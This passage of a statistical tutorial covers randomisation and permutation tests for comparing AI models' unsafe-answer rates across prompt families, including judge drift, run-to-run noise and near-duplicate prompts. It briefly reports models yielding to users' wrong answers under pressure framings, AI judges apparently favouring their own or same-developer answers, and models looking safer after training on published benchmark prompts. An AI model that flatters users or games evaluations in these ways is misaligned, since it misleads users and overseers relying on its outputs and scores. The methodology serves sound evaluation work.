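Testing whether the gap differs between families on average, while allowing it to vary from prompt to prompt, means testing a weak null hypothesis. Shuffling can give the wrong false-alarm rate for this test if the groups differ in size and spread. Suppose 20 prompts go to a model whose scores have a standard deviation of 30 points and 80 go to a model with a standard deviation of 10. If the prompts come from a large pool, the difference in means has a standard error of 6.8 points. Shuffling mixes the two sets of scores, so the shuffled differences have a standard deviation of only about 4.0. A test at the 5% level would then give a false alarm about 25% of the time when the true averages are equal.

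Wu and Ding (2018), in *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments*, recommend dividing the estimate by its standard error (studentisation) and recalculating both for every shuffle. The test is exact under the sharp null used to fill in the outcomes. In large samples, its false alarm rate under the weak null is also no higher than intended.

Wu and Ding's method covers factorial experiments, in which the experimenter assigns combinations of treatments. An evaluator might randomly assign each prompt to one of four conditions, with or without a safety instruction and with or without a critic that reviews the answer. As *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) points out, the usual sharp null sets every effect to zero for every unit, so rejecting it could mean only that the instruction works. Wu and Ding instead fill in the outcomes with the interaction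 set to zero and the other effects set to any constant. In large samples the choice of constant doesn't matter, which solves the nuisance problem.

The same principle applies to task families, although nobody assigns them as treatments. *Interaction tests with covariate-adaptive randomization* (2023) studies experiments that balance treatments within strata. It tests whether the treatment effect differs between two subgroups by dividing the difference between the two effects by its standard error. In large samples from these experiments, the usual t-test has a false alarm rate at or below the nominal level, and a corrected standard error brings the rate to that level.

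Another approach is to repeat the whole models-by-families table several times and shuffle the row labels and column labels separately within each repeat. *Quasi-randomization-based inference for multivariate Mann-Whitney effects under random missingness* (2026) uses shuffles of this kind. Four models and five families allow 4! × 5! = 2,880 such shuffles per table, compared with about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to shuffle all 20 cells. The test is exact only if these shuffles leave the distribution of the scores unchanged, which they can't do if one model is safer than another on average. For most safety tables, the test is therefore also a large-sample method.

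### Exact tests for safe-or-unsafe answers

Thirty prompts per family may be too few for a test that requires large samples. In November 2026, Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen proved in *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* that, for yes-or-no outcomes in three common designs, the ordinary randomisation test is exactly valid for the weak null of no average effect at any sample size. This test fills in the unobserved outcomes as if no unit responded to the treatment. In the first design, exactly half of the units, chosen at random, get each treatment. In the second, a fair coin decides for each unit separately, and the test uses a slightly adjusted difference in means. In the third, the experimenter pairs the units and tosses a coin within each pair.

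The third result covers McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data. Suppose an evaluator pairs up similar fraud prompts and flips a coin to decide which prompt in each pair goes to model A and which to model B. In 20 pairs, exactly one of the two answers is unsafe, and the unsafe answer is B's in 15 of them. The two-sided p-value is 0.04. The third result lets the evaluator treat this as evidence about the average gap on those prompts, as well as evidence against the models being identical.

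If the treatments don't get equal shares, doubling the one-sided p-value is enough to keep it valid. For a two-sided test, the analyst multiplies the smaller of the two one-sided p-values by four. Sudijono and colleagues also give an example with non-binary outcomes in which the ordinary test produces too many false alarms, so these guarantees don't extend to harm ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

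The theorems concern a single average effect, such as the gap in one family. They provide no exact test for the difference between two gaps.

### Comparing how two models change

The unknown average gap drops out if the analyst can subtract it within each item. Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues did this in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias in Large Language Models* (October 2026). They added mistakes typical of English learners to the prompts of three bias benchmarks and measured how much more biased the answers became. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on text with such mistakes to see whether this would reduce the increase, and gave a control version the same training on clean text.

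The table shows the change in each version's gender bias score when about 30% of the tokens in the input contained errors. The scores run from −100 to 100.

| Version of the model | WinoBias | BBQ | DiscrimEvalGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +5.2 | +7.9 | +4.1 |
| Fine-tuned on clean text | +6.5 | +13.9 | +9.1 |
| Fine-tuned on text with errors | +3.0 | −4.0 | +2.8 |

To compare two versions, Marcuzzi and colleagues calculate each item's change from the clean prompt to the altered one under each version. For each item, they then swap the two versions' changes with probability one half. They recalculate the mean difference and repeat the whole procedure 10,000 times. If c of these shuffles give a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (c + 1)/10,001. The extra 1 counts the real data as one of the possible arrangements.

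This is a test of interaction between the model and the type of prompt. If errors raise the bias of both versions by the same amount on an item, the two changes cancel, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate that amount or search over an interval. On both WinoBias and BBQ, the increase in bias was significantly smaller after training on text with errors than after training on clean text. It was significantly smaller than the original model's increase only on BBQ. None of the differences on DiscrimEvalGen were significant.

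The swaps don't correspond to any random assignment in the experiment, because every item went to both versions. They rely instead on symmetry, the assumption that under the null hypothesis a difference of +20 on an item is as likely as one of −20. Ritzwoller and colleagues describe the same test for households observed before and after a policy change, and note that such tests are often approximately valid in large samples even without symmetry. More seriously, the p-value accounts for variation between items but not between training runs. Each fine-tuned version came from a single run, and another run on the same data might have given a different result.

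The method works because a researcher can add errors to a prompt and still have recognisably the same item. It can't show whether the benefit of the training differs between benchmarks. Compared with the version trained on clean text, the increase was 17.9 points smaller on BBQ and 3.5 points smaller on WinoBias. No item belongs to both benchmarks, so testing that difference would mean comparing two separate sets of items, with the noise from both. The two scores also measure bias in different ways.

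## When scores are random and prompts are not exchangeable

The simplest randomisation tests treat each score as fixed and only the assignment as random. But a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and a judge can score the same answer differently. Tests that shuffle prompts between task families have a separate problem, because nobody assigned the prompts to families at random.

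### Why random scores need not spoil the test

Suppose an evaluator tosses a coin for each prompt to decide whether model A or model B answers it. Imagine that both models have already answered every prompt and that a judge has sealed each answer's score in its own envelope. The coin then decides only which of a prompt's two envelopes the evaluator opens.

If a prompt's two envelopes always hold the same score, the ordinary randomisation test works for those scores, whatever they are. Write S for the contents of all the envelopes. For every possible S,

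P(p-value ≤ 0.05 | S) ≤ 0.05,

so the false alarm rate averaged over all possible S is also at most 5%. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, prove a general version of this result. It requires the contents of the envelopes to be independent of the coin tosses. The noise doesn't have to be normal, equally large for every prompt, or independent from one prompt to the next.

With separate random draws, the two models' scores on a prompt can differ even when the models are identical. If both models answer every prompt unsafely half the time, their scores will differ on about half the prompts. *Fisher's Randomization Test for Causality with General Types of Treatments* (Zhong, 2025) therefore distinguishes the hypothesis that the treatment changes no individual outcome from the hypothesis that it doesn't change the distribution of outcomes. The same p-value is valid for both.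 If the models have the same distribution of scores on each prompt, the scores the evaluator sees contain no information about the coin tosses, so every assignment is as likely as it was before the scores were seen.

Users will get new answers, so evaluators usually care about the distributions that answers are drawn from. The 5% false alarm rate then refers to repetitions of the whole study with new answers and new coin tosses. In any one set of envelopes, model A may have drawn more unsafe answers than B by chance. For safe-or-unsafe scores in the balanced designs that Sudijono and colleagues cover, the test is also valid for the hypothesis that the average gap in the envelopes is zero.

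### When the noise depends on the model

The argument fails if a judge's standard drifts and the evaluator scores the models at different times. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, measured such a drift in human judges. They studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and included only models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. The share also rose among returning voters, so new voters can't explain all of the increase.

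Suppose a safety judge's unsafe rate drifts upwards by about 8.6 points over five months. The evaluator scores both models' malware answers in January, but scores model A's fraud answers in January and model B's in June. The drift adds those points to B's unsafe rate on fraud, so two identical models will seem to have a gap on fraud and none on malware.

Scoring all the answers in one random order prevents this. If that is impossible, the evaluator can include the same reference answers in every session and subtract the drift measured on them. When Chen and colleagues estimated each month's drift from other models' votes, the average trend in a model's own votes fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses reference items with fixed human labels, whose scores can change only if the judge changes.

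AI judges can change abruptly when a developer releases a new version. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy.

| Change in the judge | Effect on the same items | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| More lenient or stricter overall | Scores move but keep their order | Recalibrate the scores |
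| Different weights for the criteria | Some items change places | Score everything again with one judge |
| Loss of resolution | Most items get the same score | Don't use the new judge |

Mistral Small 3.2 lost resolution on the proposals, giving 93% of them the same score although it still wrote a specific rationale for each. On code reviews, its scores still separated good work from bad. If a safety judge lost resolution on only one task family, the gap in that family would shrink towards zero and the table would show an interaction, even if one judge had scored everything on the same day. Zhang and Yang propose checking each new judge with about 200 calls on reference items from the relevant domain.

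Scoring the models in separate batches is risky even without a known drift, because any difference between the batches becomes part of the measured gap. Tossing a coin to decide which model goes first barely helps. There are only two possible assignments, and under the hypothesis of no difference they give gaps of the same size, so the two-sided p-value is always 1. Shuffling individual answers instead can give a tiny p-value, but the coin toss doesn't justify this because it randomized only the order of the models.

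A judge who knows which model wrote an answer can also give identical answers different scores. Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, and a safety evaluator can do the same. The judge may still recognise a model by its style, but not if the two models have the same distribution of answers, because their styles are then the same too. A test of whether the distributions are the same therefore stays valid. The style biases described earlier can still invalidate a test of whether the models are equally safe, because equally safe models can differ in style.

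### What the noise costs

Noise that is independent of the assignment doesn't cause extra false alarms, but it makes real gaps harder to detect. In the 1,000-answer example, with 50 shared prompts run once each, the gap in one family has a standard error of 7.2 points. A test at the 5% level then detects a true gap of 10 points about 28% of the time. Without run-to-run noise, the standard error would be 4.0 points and the test would detect the gap about 71% of the time.

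Asking a judge to score the same answer several times has limited benefit because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that juries made of repeated samples add little when the samples' errors are correlated. If the errors of any two calls have a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten calls removes only 18% of the error variance.

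Random judging errors also shrink the measured gap between models, which is a bigger problem for tests of interaction. Suppose model A's true unsafe rate is 20% and model B's is 30% on both fraud and malware. The judge mislabels a random 5% of fraud answers and a random 20% of malware answers, regardless of which model wrote them.

| | Fraud | Malware |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, as scored | 23% | 32% |
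| Model B, as scored | 32% | 38% |
| Gap as scored | 9 points | 6 points |
| True gap | 10 points | 10 points |

These errors can't create a gap between two models with equal unsafe rates, so a test of "no gap" remains valid. But they make equal gaps look unequal, and collecting more data won't fix this. To correct for it, the evaluator can have people label a sample of answers from each family to estimate the judge's two error rates (safe answers labelled unsafe, and unsafe answers labelled safe), then divide each observed gap by one minus the sum of those rates. Here the corrected gaps are 9/0.9 = 10 and 6/0.6 = 10. If the judge's error rates also differ between the models, each model needs its own correction.

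### Sampling noise as an experiment

The randomness in a model's answers can also serve as the random assignment. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) gives the example of a language model that writes two pitches for a loan, one of which is picked at random and shown to a potential lender. Comparing lenders who saw the more concrete pitch of their pair with those who saw the less concrete one shows whether the more concrete pitches work better. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of concreteness, because more concrete pitches may also differ in other ways, such as telling more of a story.

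Evaluators often have no record of the probability P that the model would produce the kind of answer it gave. The analysis needs the weight 1/P, which Athey and colleagues estimate by running the model again until that kind of answer has appeared r times. If this takes T runs, T/r is an unbiased estimate of 1/P with variance (1 − P)/(rP²). When P is 20% and r is 5, the evaluator needs 25 runs on average, and the estimated weight has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The extra runs therefore add noise to the estimated effect but no bias.

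The method assumes that the replays come from the same process as the original answers, with the same model version, prompt and sampling temperature (which controls how random the answers are). Adding repeats to an old safety evaluation requires the same assumption, which Athey and colleagues show how to check. Suppose an evaluator ran each prompt once in March and nine more times in June. If nothing changed, the March answer is equally likely to be any of the ten. Among prompts with three unsafe answers out of ten, the March answer should be unsafe about 30% of the time. If it is unsafe 60% of the time, the model or the judge has probably changed, and the evaluator shouldn't treat the June runs as repeats of the March ones.

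### Swapping models and shuffling prompts

When both models answer every prompt, an evaluator can test for a difference by swapping the model labels within each prompt. If the models have the same distribution of scores on a prompt and answer it independently, a safe answer from model A and an unsafe one from model B is as likely as the reverse. This is true whether the prompt is a mild question about stereotypes or a detailed request for ransomware, because the test compares scores only within each prompt.

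When each prompt is run several times, what the evaluator should swap depends on the null hypothesis. Shuffling individual answers within each prompt is valid for testing whether the models answer every prompt alike, but not for testing the weaker hypothesis that they are equally safe on average over the family. With ten prompts run five times each and the same noise as before, shuffling individual answers rejects the weaker hypothesis about 22% of the time when it is true. Swapping all five of model A's answers to a prompt with all five of model B's preserves the model-by-prompt variation and returns the false rejection rate to about 5%.

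A test of interaction has to compare prompts from different families. An analyst can do this by calculating the gap between the models on each prompt and shuffling the family labels. Shuffling leaves the average gap unchanged, so the analyst doesn't need to know it. However, the method requires the gaps to be exchangeable between families, and no random assignment guarantees that they are. Zhang and Zhao call such a procedure a quasi-randomisation test, even when its calculations are identical to those of a randomisation test.

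The main example is a Melbourne hospital that withdrew weekend allied health services (such as physiotherapy) from six wards, one ward a month, in random order. Zhang and Zhao tested whether patients then stayed longer. Shuffling the order of the wards, which the hospital had randomised, gave a p-value of 0.083 for a simple difference in means. Shuffling patients between wards gave a p-value below 0.0001, but the wards had different specialties, so their patients were not exchangeable, just as fraud and malware prompts are not. With a better test statistic, which adjusted for differences between wards, shuffling the ward order gave a p-value of 0.004.

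### Unequal spread and unequal numbers of prompts

Suppose the average gap is the same on malware and bias questions, but the gaps on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 40 points for malware and 10 for bias. If the two sets also differ in size, shuffling gives the wrong standard error. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that this happens because shuffling effectively divides each family's variance by the other family's number of prompts.

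- true variance of the difference: s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂
- variance under shuffling: approximately s₁²/n₂ + s₂²/n₁

| Malware prompts | Bias prompts | True standard error | Standard error under shuffling | False alarms at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 75 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 5% |
| 30 | 120 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 28% |
| 120 | 30 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 0.04% |

The test rejects too often when the family with the larger spread has fewer prompts. When that family has more prompts, the test hardly ever gives a false alarm but misses many real interactions. Using equal numbers of prompts solves the problem for two families in large samples, which is a good reason to plan for it.

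Studentising the difference fixes the mismatch in large samples. Ritzwoller and colleagues tested this on samples of 100 people from American earnings data, adjusted so that men and women had the same average. The ordinary shuffle rejected too often, while the studentised version had about the right false alarm rate.

With more than two families, the usual F statistic has the same weakness. *A randomization-based perspective of analysis of variance* (2016) finds in simulations that it gives too many false alarms when the larger spreads occur in the smaller groups. Ritzwoller and colleagues give a studentised alternative,

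T = Σ (nⱼ/sⱼ²)(gⱼ − ḡ)²,

where, for family j, gⱼ is the average gap, sⱼ² is the variance of the gaps across prompts and nⱼ is the number of prompts. The overall average ḡ weights each family by nⱼ/sⱼ². Families with noisy gaps therefore count for less.

Studentising works badly when unsafe answers are rare, because the standard error is then hard to estimate. If two models give different scores on 2% of the possible prompts in a family, there is a 67% chance that their scores never differ on a sample of 20 prompts. The estimated standard error for that family is then zero, so T can't be calculated, even though the family's true average gap may not be zero. The evaluator needs more prompts in that family, or a method for rare events.

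### Near-duplicate prompts

Both the ordinary and the studentised shuffle treat every prompt as separate evidence. Suppose the fraud and malware families each contain 40 prompts, made by filling in each of four templates ten times, and the gaps on two prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of each family's average gap is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times that for 40 unrelated prompts, so shuffling individual prompts gives a false alarm about 30% of the time.

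Shuffling whole templates fixes this. The number of templates then limits how small the p-value can be, just as the number of requests did earlier. The p-value can't go below 0.03 with four templates per family or 0.10 with three, however many prompts the evaluator made from each template.

The evaluator can compute a confidence interval with a bootstrap that draws whole templates with replacement from each family and recalculates the difference many times. Zhang and Yang do this with their proposals, counting 62 rewritten versions as variants of existing proposals rather than as additional ones. The bootstrap understates uncertainty when there are very few templates. With four per family, its standard error is typically about 13% too small.

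Swapping models within prompts is less sensitive to duplicates. To test whether both models answer every prompt alike, the evaluator can swap them separately on each near-duplicate. To test whether they are equally safe on average over a family, the evaluator should swap them on all prompts from a template at once. Either way, the evaluator should define the clusters before looking at the scores.

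### Published prompts

Developers may train a model on a published benchmark, deliberately or by accident. Suppose model A's unsafe rate on new prompts is 20% and model B's is 30%, for both fraud and malware. But 60% of the fraud prompts come from a public benchmark that was in B's training data, and B refuses all of them. B's measured unsafe rate on fraud is then 0.4 × 30% = 12%. B appears to be 8 points safer than A on fraud and 10 points less safe on malware, although it is less safe on new prompts in both families. A model can also fail on the published wording of a scenario but refuse most rewordings, which makes it look less safe than it is.

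Studentising doesn't help here, because the average gap really does differ between these two sets of prompts. It would be a mistake, though, to attribute the difference to the subject matter. An evaluator can check this by writing new prompts for every family and reporting the gaps on published and new prompts separately. If the test shuffles family labels, it should shuffle them separately within the published prompts and within the new ones.

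New prompts may also be harder or easier than published ones. An evaluator who writes 200 fraud prompts can avoid this problem by publishing a random 100 and keeping the rest private. Once developers have trained new models, comparing the two halves gives a true randomisation test of whether publication changed the gap. Near-duplicates have to stay in the same half, because otherwise training on the published prompts could also affect answers to the private ones.

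### Framings that an evaluator can assign

An evaluator can present the same request in several ways, but can't turn a bias question into a malware request. For example, the evaluator might randomly assign each request a neutral or threatening introduction and give both models the same version. This random assignment makes an exact test of interaction possible. In this invented example, each model answers each of eight requests ten times, and the numbers are B's unsafe answers minus A's.

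| | Gap on each request | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral introduction | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 |
| Threatening introduction | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4 |

The null hypothesis is that the introduction doesn't affect the gap on any request. If so, the eight gaps would have been the same under all 70 possible assignments. Only the actual assignment and the one that swaps the two groups give a difference of 3 or more in either direction, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. The test isn't affected by the size of the average gap or by whether the introduction makes both models less safe. With random scores, the null hypothesis is that the introduction doesn't change the distribution of the gap on any request.

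An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, used such framings to study whether pressure makes models agree with a user's wrong answer. They told each of six models to prioritise either the truth or the user's satisfaction. They also switched four kinds of pressure on or off: demanding obedience, belittling the model, making approval conditional on compliance, and insisting on the user's version of reality. This gave 2 × 2⁴ = 32 framings of each multiple-choice question.

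Demanding obedience multiplied the odds of yielding to the wrong answer by about 6.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5 but by about 0.55 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both effects are statistically significant in An and colleagues' analysis, which accounts for correlation between answers to the same question. Because the effects go in opposite directions, no change of scale can remove this interaction between model and framing.

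An and colleagues asked every question in all 32 framings instead of drawing one at random. Like sharing prompts between models, this makes the comparisons more precise, but it takes about 960,000 answers per model, compared with about 30,000 if each question were asked in one framing.

Even when framings are assigned at random, the results apply only to the wordings used. The published example of demanding obedience is a single short passage that tells the model to follow instructions and not argue. Another passage with the same meaning might affect GPT-5 and Gemini differently, and 30,000 questions don't show whether it would. An evaluator could write twenty versions of each kind of pressure, draw one at random for each question, and treat the versions as clusters in the analysis.

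## Experiments that repeat the run or the scoring

The examples so far used invented values for the noise in a cell, such as a run-to-run standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Several recent experiments measured this noise by running the same prompts again or by giving the same answers to several judges. Rerunning a model changes its refusals less than one might expect, but changes its behaviour in long tasks more. Changing the judge often affects the scores more than rerunning the model does.

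### The same harmful prompts, twenty times

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the 70,080 answers as refusals, partial answers or full compliance. The share of requests that got more than one label across a model's 20 answers ranged from 18% for Gemma to 28% for Qwen 3.

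This may be less noise than it sounds, because a request counts as changed even if 19 of its 20 answers got the same label. The 20 answers also differ in temperature, not just seed. With temperature fixed, between 5% and 12% of requests changed label at 0, and between 13% and 24% at 1.

A better measure for comparing models is how often an answer departs from the usual label for its prompt. When partial answers are counted as unsafe, leaving only two labels, 3.2% of answers did so on average. If a share q of a prompt's answers has the less common label, the run-to-run variance is q(1 − q), which can't exceed q. The average run-to-run variance is therefore at most about 0.034 (after a small correction for having only 20 runs), which is a standard deviation of 18 points. The binomial formula gives a single answer a variance of p(1 − p), which averages 0.139 over the four models. Rerunning therefore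 accounts for at most about a quarter of that variance, and differences between prompts account for the rest.

When each prompt is run once, the run-to-run standard error of an unsafe rate is at most 0.6 points across all 876 prompts, but it could be 3.4 points for a family of 30.

Those averages hide large differences between kinds of harm. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and compared their stability for Llama 3.1 8B.

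| Category | Prompts | Average share of answers with the prompt's most common label | Prompts where that share is below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 15 | 99.0% | 0% |
| Hacking | 118 | 86.2% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 82.2% | 20% |
| Copyright | 112 | 56.8% | 89% |

With 112 prompts run once each, the run-to-run standard error could be as high as 4.7 points for copyright requests, but no more than 0.9 points for self-harm requests. An analyst who uses one noise estimate for all families would be too confident about gaps on copyright requests and might report noise there as an interaction.

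The categories are rough. Keyword matching left 292 prompts uncategorised and put only 15 in self-harm. The table implies about 132 unstable prompts, while Larsen's overall figure for this model is 14.3%, or about 125, perhaps because some prompts matched the keywords of two categories. The contrast between copyright and self-harm is still far too large for such errors to explain.

All four models are small, and larger ones may be steadier. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had models answer each question of MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, ten times. Answers were scored from 1 to 10, and the estimated variance in score between a model's answers to the same question was 0.27 for Qwen 2.5 7B and zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But these scores measure quality, and a model can write equally good answers every time and still refuse a borderline request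 on one run and comply on another.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12% to 58% of answers were identical between runs at that setting, because how the software batches requests slightly changes its arithmetic. Between 1.0% and 4.3% of the refusal verdicts flipped, but the totals barely changed because the flips nearly cancelled out.

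Some apparent run-to-run noise also comes from the judge, and the amount differed between models. At a temperature of zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to 643 of Larsen's prompts, and the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled those answers inconsistently on one prompt (0.2%). Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to 154 prompts, and the judge was inconsistent on nine (5.8%).

### Run-to-run noise in a gap

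Larsen's figures describe one model at a time. The gap between two models on shared prompts has a different mixture of noise, which Wang measured on tests of mathematics and programming. For models A and B,

variance of (A − B) = variance across questions of the expected difference + average run-to-run variance of the difference.

Wang calls the first part data noise and the second part prediction noise. In the notation for repeated cells, they are 2σ²(model×prompt) and 2σ²(run).

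At temperatures of 0.7 to 1, prediction noise tended to be larger than data noise. Wang had about 1,000 answers per problem from each model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. Wang also compared two versions of a model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks. The two versions had been the same until their training diverged, and the standard error from data noise was about one sixth of that from prediction noise.

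Suppose two models both solve the same half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Each model's score on a random problem has a variance of 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from differences in problem difficulty and 0.09 from variation between runs. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on the same problem removes the 0.16 but doubles the 0.09 to 0.18, because the two models' runs are independent. Variation between runs therefore accounts for all of the variance in the gap, compared with 36% of the variance in each model's score.

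Real models don't have identical strengths, but developers train them on similar data with similar methods, and Wang found that models with similar overall scores tend to do well on the same questions. The balance between prediction noise and data noise also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, which tests whether a model can work out what a short program does, most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. A model that alternates between two answers at a high temperature may give only one of them at a low temperature, and any disagreement with the other model then recurs in every run.

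Estimating data noise from a few runs requires subtracting the prediction noise that remains in the averages. The mean-squares calculation for repeated cells includes this correction. Without it, Wang's estimates on MATH500 with five runs per problem had errors of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

Safety tests may have more data noise than these tests of correctness. Two developers can train their models to refuse different requests, and rerunning the tests won't average out that difference.

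### Several judges for the same answers

Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It gave the same label as the first judge, Claude, to 89.1% of 35,005 answers. But when partial answers are counted as unsafe, the unsafe rate is 13.0% with the Llama judge and 19.6% with Claude. This 6.6-point difference is about ten times the run-to-run standard error for a whole set of 876 prompts.

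In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing used a method called total evaluation error to find which parts of a safety evaluation cause the most variation. The evaluator runs a small pilot, estimates the variance from each source and uses the estimates to predict the standard error of other designs. For the safety benchmark AILuminate, three judges scored 141 answers that four leading models had given to 36 prompts, with up to five wordings of the instructions and eight repeats.

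| Source | Share of the variance of the average score |
|---|---|
| Overall strictness of the judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between answers in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Disagreement between judges about particular answers | 16.7% |
| Different reactions of judges to the wording of the instructions | 12.4% |
| Wording of the instructions, on average over judges | less than 0.5% |
| Repeated scoring by the same judge | less than 0.5% |

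About 94% of the scores were "safe", and most of the variance came from the few borderline answers. Messing also found that repeated scoring was much noisier in some categories than in others. The variance was 0.001 for specialised advice (a standard deviation of 3 points) and 0.033 for sex crimes (18 points).

The largest source in that table has little effect on safety gaps. If one judge scores both models and is a bit too strict with everything, most of the extra strictness cancels when one model's score is subtracted from the other's. Disagreement about particular answers can distort the gap more, because some of it may depend on which model wrote the answer. Messing's method doesn't separately estimate the part that does.

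| Where the judge is too strict | Effect on the measured gap |
|---|---|
| On all answers | Shrinks a little in every family |
| On one family, whichever model wrote the answer | Shrinks in that family |
| On one model's style, in every family | Shifts in every family |
| On one model's style, in one family | Shifts in that family |

A judge that is too strict on only one task family can therefore create an apparent interaction or hide a real one, just as the random judging errors described earlier made equal gaps look unequal.

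*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found strictness of this kind. Six judges scored the same GPT-4o mini answers to 300 questions about regulated advice and automated decisions and 56 about violence and similar harms. The judges were fairly close on violence. On the other questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most answers unsafe, explaining that an AI model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges were much more lenient. GPT-4o mini, judging its own answers, gave them all the same safety label, which would hide any gap between models. Because the experiment used only one model's answers, it can't show whether a judge favours one model over another.

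High accuracy doesn't rule out such problems. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models check 600 answers to very hard exam questions against the official solutions. Gemini 3.7 Flash was right 94.1% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 95.6%. But 97% of Gemini's errors were wrong answers marked correct, compared with 41% of GPT's. Gemini's verdicts therefore put the share of correct answers 5.6 points too high, and GPT's put it 0.8 points too low. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so the leniency may be a form of self-preference, but checking this would require answers from other developers' models.

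The judge's instructions also affect which kinds of errors it makes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that accepting a wrong answer made up 81% of errors with short instructions and 52% with long ones, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Two setups that differed only in the judge model disagreed on 4.1% of all answers, but on 36.5% of the 47 most ambiguous ones. In a safety table, the choice of judge is therefore likely to affect scores more for a family of borderline requests than for a family of blatantly harmful ones.

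### An interaction that depends on the judge

An evaluator can expose these effects by having several judges score every answer and calculating the interaction separately for each judge. The data in *CyclicJudge* allow this for two benchmarks, although they measure general quality more than safety. The same five models answered the questions and scored all the answers. MT-Bench uses a scale from 1 to 10, and MindEval, which simulates conversations about mental health, uses a scale from 1 to 5 that covers empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness. The table compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.2. The last column expresses each lead as a percentage of the length of its scale and subtracts the MT-Bench figure from the MindEval one.

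| Judge | Claude's lead on MT-Bench | Claude's lead on MindEval | Difference between the leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.05 | −0.18 | −5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.25 | 0.16 | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.76 | 0.29 | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.09 | 0.77 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.03 | 1.45 | 36% |

Claude's lead is about the same on both benchmarks when Llama is the only judge, but appears only on MindEval when Claude is the only judge. The 95% margins of error for the average scores are between 0.04 and 0.17 points, so sampling noise can't explain the disagreement. Claude may favour its own answers, but Gemini and GPT-5.2 also give Claude a bigger lead on MindEval. Qwen is by far the weakest of the five models and may be a poor judge. The evidence for a real interaction is therefore decent, but the interaction's size depends heavily on the judge.

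Judges that share a bias can agree and still be wrong. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Four of five judges preferred the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators preferred it 57% of the time on average. If one model uses such formatting for advice but not for refusals, a panel of these judges might unanimously favour that model in the advice family. Labels of "safe" and "unsafe" may be less sensitive to formatting than a choice between two answers. An evaluator can test this by removing the formatting from a sample of answers and scoring them again.

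An evaluator can use five judges without making five times as many judge calls. Zhu and colleagues assign judges in rotation, so that each one scores an equal share of the answers. With five judge calls per MT-Bench question, a single randomly chosen judge picked a different top model than the full panel did 51% of the time, compared with 20% for the rotation. For a table of models and families, the evaluator should balance the rotation within each cell. Otherwise one judge could score most of a model's fraud answers and another most of its malware answers.

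Rewording the judge's instructions is a weaker check. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a judge scored each answer three times, using equivalent wordings of its instructions and without knowing which model wrote the answer. This reduces the influence of any one wording but doesn't remove a preference that the judge has under all three. Rewording is still a sensible precaution when judges are sensitive to wording. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) tested seven fairly small models that classify images and text. Across 15 equivalent wordings, the probability the models gave to "unsafe" for the same input had an average standard deviation of 16 to 30 percentage points.

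### Whether repeated runs are worth their cost

Wang recommends averaging over many runs in most controlled experiments, but Messing finds that repeats are a poor use of the budget. In Messing's safety data, going from one judge and one wording to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing further to five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

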